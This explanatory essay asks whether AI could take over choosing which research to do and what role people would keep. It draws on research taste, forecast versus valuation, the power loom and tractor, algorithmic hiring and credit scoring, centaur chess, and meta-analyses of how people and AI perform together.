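# Can AI decide what research to do, and can people be removed from the value chain?

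## What is research prioritisation, and what would removing people from it mean?

Research prioritisation means deciding which problems to work on, in what order, and with what share of money, time and computing power. A government does it when it divides a science budget between oceanography and particle physics, a drug company when it drops one programme to pay for another, and a doctoral student when choosing a thesis topic. They have to choose because resources are limited. In *Criteria for scientific choice*, Alvin Weinberg (1964), who worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, expected science to eventually demand more than society could allocate to it. Somebody would then have to choose between fields that often have no common measure, and he wanted "a scale of values" for doing so.

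Until recently, people made these choices and did most of the intellectual work that followed from them. AI agents now do much of that work. These are AI models that act over many steps, using tools to do things like run code, without a person approving each step. Could AI also take over the choosing, and would people then add anything? The answer depends a good deal on what choosing involves and on which of several meanings of "removing people" is intended.

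### The research value chain

The research value chain runs from choosing a question, through ideas, design and testing, to a checked result that someone uses and values. The stages from question to testing come from *AI in Science*, by the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), which illustrates them with a team that wants a small-molecule drug to bind to a malfunctioning protein. In *question generation*, the team identifies its problem, which is that no known molecule binds to the protein. In *idea generation*, it combines existing knowledge to define a set of molecules that may contain a suitable one, and decides what will count as success. In *design generation*, it produces particular candidates from that set, and in *testing*, it measures whether a candidate binds.

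The same four stages take different forms in other fields. In explanatory science, the question is a surprising observation, the idea is a theory that would explain it, the design is a plan for an experiment on some implication of the theory, and the test is running that experiment. In mathematics, the stages are a conjecture, an idea for a proof, the structure of the proof, and its verification. Agrawal and colleagues present the stages as a linear sequence for simplicity, but acknowledge that real teams return to earlier stages. For example, a scientist working on a design may learn something that makes her revise or drop the question. They also warn that any stage can become a bottleneck, limiting the output of the whole process however fast the other stages become.

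Their scheme ends with a finished research output, but for prioritisation it also matters whether anyone uses that output. A molecule that binds well in a dish doesn't help a patient until somebody develops it into a medicine and a doctor prescribes it. A team can complete all four stages competently and then find that nobody wanted the answer.

Prioritisation also happens after question generation. An algorithm may flag a long list of anomalies in a dataset, and somebody has to pick the few worth pursuing. A model may propose molecules that trade efficacy against safety, and somebody has to rank them before the team pays for tests. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) maps the chain differently, dividing the work of a leading AI company into six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress,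 gives each task its own subjective rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) summarises the "decide" category as covering what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. Stopping a project is therefore a priority decision too, and it usually happens in the middle of the work.

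### Problem choice and experimental taste

Researchers call skill at these decisions "research taste". Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, defines it in *My research process* (2025) as the intuitions and good judgement that guide a researcher in open-ended decisions with no obvious way to find the right answer. This includes deciding which problem to take on, which odd result to follow up, which experiment will be conclusive, and what the main claim of the finished paper should be.

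*TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste in language models, adopts his definition and splits taste into strategic taste, which is choosing what to pursue, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to pursue it. A similar distinction divides taste into *problem choice*, which is choosing which problem to work on, and *experimental taste*, which is choosing experiments for a given problem and drawing conclusions from them.

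One reason to distinguish choosing problems from designing experiments is how people learn them. Nanda compares acquiring taste to training a neural network, and data on problem choice is scarce. A researcher who designs a bad experiment may find out within hours or days, but one who picks a bad problem may not find out for months or years, and she will see the outcome of few such picks in her career. Nanda advises beginners to expect their strategic taste to lag. A machine that had to learn problem choice from how projects turn out would face the same shortage of data.

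The line is not sharp, however. *TastyBench* counts noticing an interesting anomaly as strategic taste, while Nanda describes it as a tactical sense. Both classifications are reasonable, because an anomaly worth pursuing is often a new problem. Alon (2009), in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, describes how this happens. A biologist sets out from question A towards answer B. Experiments stop working, the assumptions all look wrong, and the project enters what Alon calls "the cloud". There the biologist notices a problem C in the materials at hand, and can switch to C if it is more interesting and more feasible than B. On this account, a person who picks a topic and leaves the rest to AI agents has made the project's first choice of problem and perhaps none of the later ones.

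### Forecast and valuation

Alon also compares problems on two axes, feasibility (measured by something like the expected time to finish) and interest (the increase in knowledge that the project should bring). A problem can be dropped if another is better on both axes. The remaining problems form what optimisation theory calls a Pareto front, where any gain on one axis means a loss on the other. The choice among them depends on how one weighs the axes. Alon would give a beginning graduate student an easy problem to build confidence, and would let the head of a new laboratory look for a grand challenge to divide up among students over ten years.

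More generally, a priority needs two inputs. The *forecast* is how likely success is and how much it would cost. The *valuation* is how much success would be worth, and to whom. A funder could combine them by multiplying the chance of success by the worth of the result and dividing by the cost. Suppose two problems, A and B, compete for the same money:

| | Chance of success | Worth of result | Cost | Score |
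|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 10% | 100 | 2 | 5 |
| Problem B | 60% | 10 | 1.5 | 4 |
| A, if its true chance is lower | 5% | 100 | 2 | 2.5 |
| A, for a funder who values it less | 10% | 50 | 2 | 2.5 |

With the original numbers, the funder should start with A. If A's real chance is 5%, its score halves and B comes first. The same happens if the chance is 10% but a different funder thinks the result is worth only 50.

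The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the remedy is different. The 10% estimate was a factual mistake. One failure would not expose it, since A will probably fail on either estimate, but over a hundred projects like A we would expect ten successes at 10% and five at 5%. A forecaster with a good record on such projects would have caught the error before anyone spent the money. The two funders may agree on the odds, the cost, who would benefit and by how much, and still disagree about how much that benefit counts, which no forecast can settle.

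Funders can disagree about value and still make the same decision. A stays ahead as long as its result is worth more than 80, so a funder who valued it at 85 would make the same choice as one who valued it at 100. Some apparent disagreements about value are also disagreements about forecasts. If the second funder says 50 because she expects few patients to take the drug, better information about patients could change her mind. A disagreement is purely about value only if it would remain once the funders shared all the facts.

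Versions of this distinction are old. Physics Today's *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities*, written forty years after Weinberg's article, recounts that he separated internal criteria from external ones. The internal criteria are whether a field is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent, and assessing these is close to forecasting. The external criteria are technological, scientific and social merit, and Weinberg held that scientists who want society's money have to look for these outside their own science. The word "judgement" tends to blur this distinction. Agrawal and colleagues define it as the ability to evaluate the "practical and normative significance" of actual and possible states of the world, which for them includes both guessing at causes and weighing conflicting objectives. A machine might get good at guessing causes well before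 people agree to let it weigh objectives.

In medical research, people have ranked priorities within the same field differently. The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on priorities for research into treatments. Surveys collect the questions that people want answered. Specialists merge duplicates and remove questions that existing systematic reviews have already resolved. A public vote cuts the list to thirty or fewer, and workshop participants rank these in small groups, over up to three rounds, until ten remain. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, compared the treatments in the priorities from fourteen of these exercises with those in random samples of trials that recruited in the UK over roughly the same years. Drugs, including vaccines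 and biologicals, made up 18% of the treatments in the patients’ and clinicians’ priorities, 37% in non-commercial trials and 86% in commercial ones. A broad group that included exercise, psychological therapies, diet and social care made up 59%, 32% and 3% respectively.

Differences in valuation probably don't explain the whole gap. Crowe and colleagues note that drug trials are usually easier to design and interpret than trials of therapies or services. They also suspect that some of the patients' questions never occur to researchers. Breathing exercises for asthma became the subject of a randomised trial after the asthma partnership raised them. But difficulty can't explain everything, because commercial and non-commercial sponsors face the same methodological problems with an exercise trial, and the share of such treatments still differs between them by a factor of about ten. A more likely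 explanation is that companies and public funders place different values on a result that nobody can patent.

### Five things "removing people" can mean

With these distinctions in hand, the phrase "removing people" from research turns out to cover at least five different changes. In the case of the drug team, they are:

- People no longer execute. Agents write the analysis code and robots run the binding tests, towards a goal that somebody else has set.
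- People no longer choose. An AI system decides which protein to go after, and when to give up on it.
- People no longer check. Nobody on the team examines whether the binding result is real or an artefact of the equipment.
- People no longer answer for the outcome. If the drug harms someone, there is no person who has to explain the decision or bear the consequences.
- People are no longer the principals. A principal is the person or body on whose behalf the work is done and whose aims it is meant to serve, so in this case the research would stop being for patients, or for anyone else.

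Only the automation of execution is far advanced. The AI company Anthropic describes a ladder that its own employees climb. At first they fix a broken export button because someone asked, later they get a goal such as finding out why a network slows under load and work out the approach themselves, and at the top they decide what the team should build next quarter. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, and they can now often work out the approach too. In OpenAI's research organisation, agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour in mid-August 2026. These figures measure the volume of work. There is little serious dispute that agents are taking on more of the execution, but they still need help. Of the tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully that would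 take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention.

The other four are in dispute. OpenAI reports that its own staff still set the research's aims, pick the ideas and findings worth following up, and decide whether a system is scaled up, paused or released. That doesn't show that they need to, and the evidence so far on whether AI can make such choices is mixed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that Anthropic's Fable 5 model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs of AI safety proposals, and it puts agreement among humans at 77%.

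Whether people are needed to choose research is a separate question from whether their aims count, though people often confuse the two. Patients rarely have a say in which medical trials go ahead, and they don't run them, yet medical research is still supposed to serve them. The drug figures suggest that those who choose the trials have not always chosen as patients would have. If an AI system took over the choice from researchers, the researchers would be in roughly the position that patients are in already.

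People disagree about whether AI will take over choosing what to research. Some expect AI to acquire judgement as it acquires other capabilities. Anthropic writes that research taste "might be just another AI capability", which models fail at for a time and then get good at. Others expect judgement to stay human, and Agrawal and colleagues take as their working assumption that it is indispensable in at least some stages of science.

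These two sources disagree less than the slogans suggest. Agrawal and colleagues are looking about ten years ahead and do not rule out that AI will eventually match human judgement, while Anthropic allows that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher. Both are discussing ability, but even a machine with the exact odds and costs of A and B would still need somebody to give it a figure for what A's result is worth.

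## What did looms and tractors take over, and what did they leave to people?

People who expect humans to keep a place in research often point out that machines have taken over much human work in the past two centuries, yet most adults who want a job still have one. How much this should reassure researchers depends on which parts of the work the machines took. Weaving and farming are good cases to study because economic historians have counted the looms, the horses and the hours of labour.

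### The power loom

In weaving, the weft thread passes from side to side between the warp threads, which run lengthwise along the loom. A hand-loom weaver raised some of the warp threads, sent a shuttle carrying the weft through the gap, beat the new thread against the finished cloth, and repeated this tens of thousands of times a day. The first power looms automated all these motions, as the economist James Bessen explains in *More Machines or Better Machines?* (2008). People still had to replace the bobbin when the yarn ran out, mend broken threads and deal with shuttles that flew out of the loom. A skilled weaver could tend two power looms at once. By 1902 an American weaver tended seven or eight, and produced over 25 times as many yards an hour as a hand-loom weaver had a century earlier.

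*Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) reports that power looms automated 98% of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weaving jobs increased. Bessen attributes this to demand. Competition turned the saving in labour into lower prices, and people bought so much more cloth that the mills needed more weavers.

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) models the number of workers the cloth industry needs as L = D(p)/A, where D(p) is the amount of cloth people buy at price p and A is output per worker. In a competitive market, the model sets the price at w/A, the wage divided by output per worker, so doubling A at a constant wage halves the price. Employment then rises by half if buyers take three times as much cloth, but falls by a quarter if they take only one and a half times as much. In nineteenth-century cotton textiles,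 output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Ignoring trade, that implies a bit over three times as much labour.

It didn't last. People value their first set of clothes more than they value curtains. While cloth is expensive, many people go without, so a price cut leads to many new purchases. Once nearly everyone has clothes and curtains, further cuts lead to few. The American cotton and synthetic weaving industry employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though foreign competition caused some of the fall.

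The new factory jobs also did little for the people who had woven at home on hand looms. In Britain, cheap machine-spun yarn had first made these weavers prosperous. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates that between 1793 and 1817 they earned 93% more than they would have if their pay had kept its old relation to a building labourer's. Then the power loom spread:

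| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms | Share of cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

As the price of cloth fell, hand-loom weavers' earnings fell to bare subsistence. By the middle of the century a building labourer earned three to four times as much.

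The power loom probably wasn't the only cause of the fall in hand-loom weavers' wages. Their real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). The MIT Stone Center's summary of their research, *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), adds that weavers went from earning about twice as much as factory workers to earning 25% less. But power looms still wove only a tenth of the cloth in 1820. Allen's figures show that the number of hand-loom weavers grew by almost a third between 1806 and 1820, from 184,000 to 240,000, so competition among weavers may account for much of the early fall in wages.

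The growing workforce Bessen describes and the impoverished one Allen describes were largely different people. Mill owners hired women to run the power looms and paid them less than hand-loom weavers had been earning. British cotton weaving as a whole may not have gained jobs in this period. If each weaver ran two looms, the 400,000 power looms of 1860 would have needed about 200,000 weavers plus some assistants, no more people than had worked at hand looms forty years before.

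The Jacquard loom, which appeared in France in the first years of the nineteenth century, automated a different part of the trade. Weaving a pattern into silk requires raising different warp threads for each pass of the shuttle. On older looms an assistant did this by pulling cords. Joseph-Marie Jacquard's mechanism instead used a chain of punched cards, one for each pass, and the holes in each card determined which threads went up. A designer drew the pattern and a card cutter translated the drawing into holes. The loom could then repeat the pattern as often as anyone wanted. It did away with the assistant's job, but the designer still decided how the silk would look.

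### The tractor

American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and fewer than 3 million in 1960 (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*). Tractors supplied 11% of the pulling power on farms in 1920 and 97% in 1960, when there were more than 4.5 million of them. The change took decades, partly because early tractors could plough but could not cultivate a field of growing crops. The Farmall, released in 1924, was the first general-purpose tractor that could. In 1940, about four-fifths of the farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules.

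Tractors also saved human labour in the fields and in looking after the animals. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 they saved at least 3.44 billion hours a year, the work of about 1.72 million people. This accounts for 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Farm employment shrank, whereas employment in factory weaving had grown. Bessen's formula suggests this is because people who already have enough to eat don't eat much more when food gets cheaper.

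Farmers still decided what to grow, and tractors gave them more to decide. A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. Feeding horses and mules, on and off farms, took about 93 million acres in 1915 but only 5 million by 1960, so farmers could use the rest to grow food and fibre for people. Many tractor owners changed their mix of crops and took on more land. In a study of North and South Dakota, 44% of them had expanded, by an average of 139 acres.

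However, this was true only of the farmers who remained. Farms had around two workers each throughout the period, so a machine that reduced the number of workers also reduced the number of farms. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that without the tractor there would have been at least 956,000 more farms in 1960, each with somebody deciding what to plant. The tractor therefore reduced the number of people making these decisions, even though it didn't automate the decisions themselves.

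### Why strategic judgement might be different

In both cases the machine carried out a decision that a person had already made, and the result was easy to inspect. The standard cotton cloth in Allen's calculations came in pieces 29 yards long and 28 inches wide, with 84 weft threads and 77 warp threads to the inch. A merchant could check all of that with a ruler and a magnifying glass, and a farmer could see whether the tractor had ploughed the field. By contrast, it may take years to find out that a research problem was a bad choice.

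Displaced workers could also, at least in principle, move to work that machines could not do. Allen summarises Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's model of why such work keeps appearing. In the model, automation at first reduces employment and labour's share of income, and may reduce wages. But cheaper labour makes it more profitable to invent new, complex tasks that only people can do, and under many circumstances this stabilises employment and pay. According to Allen, new and more productive jobs of this sort were presumably behind the rise in British real wages that began around the 1840s.

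Automating strategic judgement could break this pattern. Strategic judgement means deciding where to use machines, where to use people, and which new tasks to create. A weaver who gave up his hand loom could hope for a job in a trade that machines had not entered, because other people were setting up such trades. If machines became better than people at deciding which trades to set up, and could also do the new jobs, a displaced worker would have no such trade to move to. Choosing what to research is part of strategic judgement, since research determines which machines and tasks will exist.

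In the 1780s and 1790s Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, spent about £30,000 on mechanical looms without producing a commercially viable one. William Horrocks succeeded in the early 1800s with a loom that averaged only 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, when a good hand-loom weaver averaged 65. His loom could compete because weavers' high earnings had raised the price of cloth. Allen calculates that if weavers had earned what they did before the boom, a power loom would have needed to reach about 70 passes a minute to cover its costs. High wages made even a mediocre power loom worth inventing, but inventors and the people who paid them decided to work on it.

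### How well the contrast holds

The line between carrying out a decision and making one is less clear than this suggests. Allen attributes the extra pay hand-loom weavers earned in their good years to the scarcity of their skill. A weaver had to judge by sight and touch how hard to beat the weft and when a thread was about to break. The power loom made much of this skill worthless, so it automated some judgement as well as physical work.

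It also created a need for another kind of judgement. Bessen reports that a new weaver might keep a power loom running only 20% of the time, because beginners caused errors and were slow to notice them. A better weaver could get four times as much cloth out of the same machine. In *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (2012), Bessen finds that much of the growth in output per hour came from improvements in the workers, who learned to spend less time monitoring each loom. People in research might likewise move up from doing the work to supervising it and then to choosing it, but only if there is always some higher level at which people are better than machines, which the history of weaving doesn't guarantee.

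Mechanisation also moved decisions from workers to owners. Manufacturers supplied the hand-loom weaver with yarn and paid him by the piece, but he worked at home and set his own hours. Allen assumes a five-day week, on the grounds that weavers commonly took Monday off as well as Sunday. In the mill, the owner decided how fast people worked and when they went home, and the power looms ran for 12 to 14 hours a day. Allen counts this among the reasons such a slow machine could compete.

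Machinery was not always the main reason workers lost skilled work. *De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2023) used an 1899 US Department of Labor study that compared hand and machine production. It found that adopting powered machinery led to deskilling, but accounted for only 7–15% of it in the sample. The way owners divided up the work probably explains much of the rest.

Most workers in these histories therefore never had much strategic judgement to lose, but they did lose control over their working day to other people. If AI took over the choice of research problems, the people who choose them now, such as laboratory heads and funders, would lose most directly. For a junior researcher who already works on whatever problem the head of the laboratory assigns, the only change might be that an AI assigns it instead.

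Displaced workers could not always move on to other work. Between 1820 and 1832, the share of British cotton cloth woven on power looms rose from a tenth to more than half, but the number of hand-loom weavers fell by only about 5%. Acemoglu and Johnson explain that the weavers stayed because they had few other options. New kinds of work eventually appeared, but a man weaving in 1820 may well have been too old by then to benefit.

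Thousands of employers and inventors created the new trades through separate decisions influenced by wages and prices. An AI system that chose one company's research programme would leave most such decisions to people. Machines would have to take over these decisions across most of the economy to keep displaced workers like the weaver from moving into new trades.

### Are workers like horses?

Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, worried that machines might replace workers as they had replaced horses. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he expected the human role in production to shrink as the role of horses had on farms, "to the point where they were all replaced by tractors". Accepting lower pay would not necessarily save workers' jobs. In a short article the same year, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job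 Loss* (2016), Leontief observed that a farmer could not put off buying a tractor by feeding his horses fewer oats.

Output per worker can rise even as machines replace the workers. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) suggests dividing the harvest by the number of horses. By that measure, horses appear to become more productive while tractors are replacing them. The same was true of telephone operators, and he joked that their productivity would become infinite when the last one was discharged. Output per researcher could likewise rise at a laboratory while its researchers had less and less to do.

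Leontief did not think the comparison was exact. "Human beings are not horses," he wrote in the 1979 article, because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. Another difference is that horses never owned the farms or bought the grain. Farmers used tens of millions of acres to feed them, but only while it was worthwhile, and then turned the land to other uses. People are customers and owners as well as workers, so an economy that no longer needed their labour could still produce things for them.

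This is a good reply to the claim that work would stop serving people's aims, but it does much less to show that anyone would still need their labour or judgement. Leontief's example was a prosperous Iowa farm family. Fifty years earlier they had worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses, and now they worked much less. Their earnings from labour were perhaps no higher, but they lived far better because they owned the machines and received the income from them. The economist Timothy Taylor objects on his blog, Conversable Economist, that about 90% of the family's neighbours had left farming in the meantime.

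The hand-loom weavers did not own the power looms, and hardly any of them could vote, so being human protected them less than the reply implies. But Leontief was too pessimistic about jobs. Taylor notes that unemployment did not rise steadily in the decades after 1982, as Leontief had expected, although inequality did increase.

### Which part of the job goes

Automation can raise wages in one office job and lower them in another, depending on which tasks it takes over. In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over many routine tasks in both jobs. Accounting clerks lost mostly the simpler tasks, so the remaining work required more expertise. Their wages rose, but their numbers fell because fewer people could do the work. Inventory clerks lost more of the expert tasks, so more people could do the remaining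 work, and employment rose while wages fell.

A researcher who picks the problem while AI agents write the code is roughly like the accounting clerk. If an AI system picked the problem and she prepared the samples and fixed the equipment, she would be closer to the inventory clerk. Jobs like that might be plentiful but pay less.

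## What happened when machines took over judgements before?

Looms and tractors carried out decisions that people had already made. Since the mid-twentieth century, lenders and employers have also handed over some of their decisions, at first to simple formulas. These cases are closer to research prioritisation, because the machine replaced a person's prediction.

### Predicting what people will do

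In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on whether clinicians predict their patients' behaviour better than statistics do. The dispute was about how to combine information that had already been collected, such as a patient's test results, life history and ratings from an interviewer. Grove and Meehl distinguish two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the information over, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the mechanical method, an equation turns the same information into a prediction. Across 136 studies of many kinds of prediction, the equation almost always did as well as the expert or better.

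Grove, Zald and colleagues found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that mechanical methods were on average only about 10% more accurate than experts. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical methods were substantially better in 33–47% of studies. But an equation costs much less to run than an expert, so there is good reason to use one even when it is no more accurate. People still had to interview the patient and decide what was worth predicting.

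An expert who sees the equation's answer might do better than the expert or the equation alone, because she can overrule the equation when she knows something it leaves out. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied managers with this power at fifteen firms. The firms were hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work, and introduced an online test of skills and personality. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on which answers had predicted good performance in the past. Managers saw the rating but could still hire whomever they preferred.

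The firms wanted people who would stay. The median worker spent the first several weeks in paid training and left after 99 days. Different sites adopted the test at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25% longer.

Managers often went against the rating, for example by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. On average, they made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. A manager whose exception rate was about ten percentage points higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. If managers had made exceptions only because they had learned something useful in an interview, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

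Some applicants whom managers passed over were hired by the same firm in a later month, so they could be compared with the people hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired before them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer than the reds hired before them. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired before them, a difference too small to be sure of. Managers who made many exceptions didn't seem to get more productive workers, at least in the firms that recorded output per hour.

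The study was observational, and its data cover hires but not job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have made an exception. The result still held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as vacancies.

The bigger doubt is whether this finding applies to skilled work. Hoffman and colleagues say that a manager's private impressions may be worth more there, citing a study by Li and Agha in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals picked up information about quality that CVs and other metrics did not capture. That study is about choosing research, so it is more relevant here than the call-centre evidence. But it compared reviewers with CVs and metrics, whereas a current AI model can read the proposal.

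### Lending by formula

Credit scoring went further than the hiring test, because in much consumer lending the formula made the decision by itself. Before scoring, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), an underwriter judged each application from experience, sometimes with the help of a rulebook, and two underwriters could weigh the same facts differently. Lenders also often applied their criteria one at a time, so an applicant with too much debt for her income might be turned down before anyone looked at her excellent repayment record. A scoring model combines the factors, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

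Large shops and finance companies started using credit-scoring models in the late 1950s. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest American banks, finance companies and card issuers had them. Scoring a few million applications costs a lender little more than scoring a few hundred, and the Federal Reserve thinks lenders probably couldn't have offered so many small loans at the rates they did without these low costs. As with cloth, lower costs led to far more business, but lenders didn't need more underwriters to handle it, because the formula could make the additional decisions.

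Scores took over forecasting which applicants would repay a loan, but people still decided how much risk to take by setting the cut-off. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $50 and a default costs it $950. The lender breaks even on applicants with a 5% chance of default, since 95% of $50 and 5% of $950 are both $47.50. A lender that wanted to win customers in a new town might accept 7%, while a more cautious one might stop at 3%, because they value new customers and losses differently even though they use the same score. But setting one cut-off for a million applicants takes far fewer people than reading a million applications.

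Lenders also kept human judgement for multimillion-dollar loans to large businesses. These loans are few, and the circumstances of each tend to be unusual and complicated. A formula has to be built from many similar cases, and the traditional rule of thumb is that a model of loan defaults needs data on at least 1,500 defaults.

Critics of credit scoring argued that a person reading the file could notice an error in it, or take account of an illness that explained some missed payments. The Federal Reserve found that scores predicted risk for the whole population and for every major demographic group. This is good evidence against the worry that scores don't work for some groups, but it doesn't help an individual whose record is wrong.

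### Chess with and without people

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The following year he played the first "advanced chess" match, in which both players could consult an engine, a program that analyses positions and recommends moves. Between 2005 and 2008, a series of "freestyle" tournaments admitted any combination of people and computers. These teams became known as centaurs. Two American amateurs won the first tournament, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. In an interview published by chess24 (2017), Kasparov recalled concluding that a weak player with a better process could beat a strong player when both had machines.

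According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), the freestyle teams of those years outperformed both the best humans and the best machines. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later and stronger engine, Stockfish 4, to check the moves of freestyle teams and of engines competing alone in the same period. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but did slightly worse than the engines when ranked by the size of their errors. The human contribution was probably real, but smaller than *Modeling the Centaur* suggests.

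In correspondence chess, players may use engines and have days to think about a move. Jon Edwards, a world champion at it, gives an example of what a person could add in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). In a position from an opening book, the engines of the time rated highly a line that won a pawn, but the extra pawn was useless because the opponent could block it permanently. Edwards found a different rook move that led to an endgame he could win, too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate.

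Engines based on neural networks have since closed most of these gaps. Edwards won his world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. He reports that strong correspondence events now regularly finish without anyone winning a game. These draws leave little for a person to improve, though they don't prove that the players add nothing, since near-perfect play on both sides may lead to a draw. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine playing alone came first and the best centaur came third.

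Chess engines changed which human skills mattered. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the same players in conventional chess, centaur chess, and engine chess, where people choose and tune an engine that then plays by itself. Once engines entered, skill at ordinary chess stopped predicting results. Skill at working with engines began to matter instead, and it was unrelated or even negatively related to skill at chess. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, describes this as a shift from making strategic judgements towards coordinating increasingly autonomous machines.

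These tournaments don't show that researchers will be needed to manage AI agents, because the players were competing with other people who also had engines. A player who tunes an engine well will beat one who tunes it badly, even if neither is needed. Machines have also started to do the managing. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) says that the human in a centaur usually contributed by deciding which engine to trust when they disagreed. It describes a system that combines up to ten chess programs with different strategies, switches between them without human help, and plays better than AlphaZero, the program it started from. *Modeling the Centaur* paired an engine with a program that imitates human players, and trained a network to decide which of the two should move. The network, which had no chess knowledge built in, did this better than a chess expert.

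Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has applied the comparison to software. He thinks engineers working with AI currently do better than engineers or AI alone, but that this period may be very brief, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*.

### Does adding a person help?

To find out whether chess was typical, we need to compare people alone, AI alone, and the two together on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 measurements of the difference in performance. It puts these on a common scale using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores among participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

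On the measures these experiments used, people with AI did better on average than people alone (by 0.64), but worse than the better of people or AI alone (by 0.23).

The average hides a sharp split. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, with a gain of 0.46. When the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI, with a loss of 0.54. One group of researchers had run the same experiment on several tasks, with an AI system of the same accuracy and participants from the same pool, and two of them illustrate the split:

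| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Someone who can recognise most birds has a fair idea of which ones she can't, but if she is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, she won't know when to defer to the AI and will overrule its correct answers as well as its wrong ones. The managers in the hiring study may also not have known when to defer.

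The type of task mattered too. The combination did 0.27 worse than the better party alone when people had to pick from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 better when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain could have been chance, because it was based on only 34 measurements. Prioritisation involves both types of task, since somebody has to come up with possible projects as well as choose among them.

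Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. As of October 2026, it covered 1,955 measurements from 420 papers, nearly all of them not in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 54 experiments had also tested the AI alone. In these, the combination again did worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35, or by 0.20 with outliers removed.

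It gives less support to the hopeful half of the 2024 result. Generative AI improved people's performance by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger party, but not when the person was. When the person is stronger, the combination has to outperform her to beat the better of the two, so a strong human may gain less from an AI partner than the bird pictures suggest. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation across very different experiments, but it suggests that a research team should consider dividing the work before giving a person a veto over everything the AI proposes.

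### Which research decisions are similar

In all these cases people had set the goal in advance, and results came back quickly and often. The firms wanted workers who stayed, and half left within about three months. Lenders wanted their money back and had thousands of old loans to look at. A chess engine can play itself millions of times, and the rules determine who won. Having clear goals and frequent results made it possible to score the machines against people and then improve them.

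Some research decisions are much like this. A drug team choosing which molecules to test next can compare hundreds of predictions with measured binding strengths. A team training AI models can try a change on a small model and see within hours or days whether it helped. Estimates of how long a project will take, or whether an experiment will work at all, can also be checked fairly soon. For choices like these, the precedents suggest that machines will overtake people, and that letting a person keep the final say may then make the results worse.

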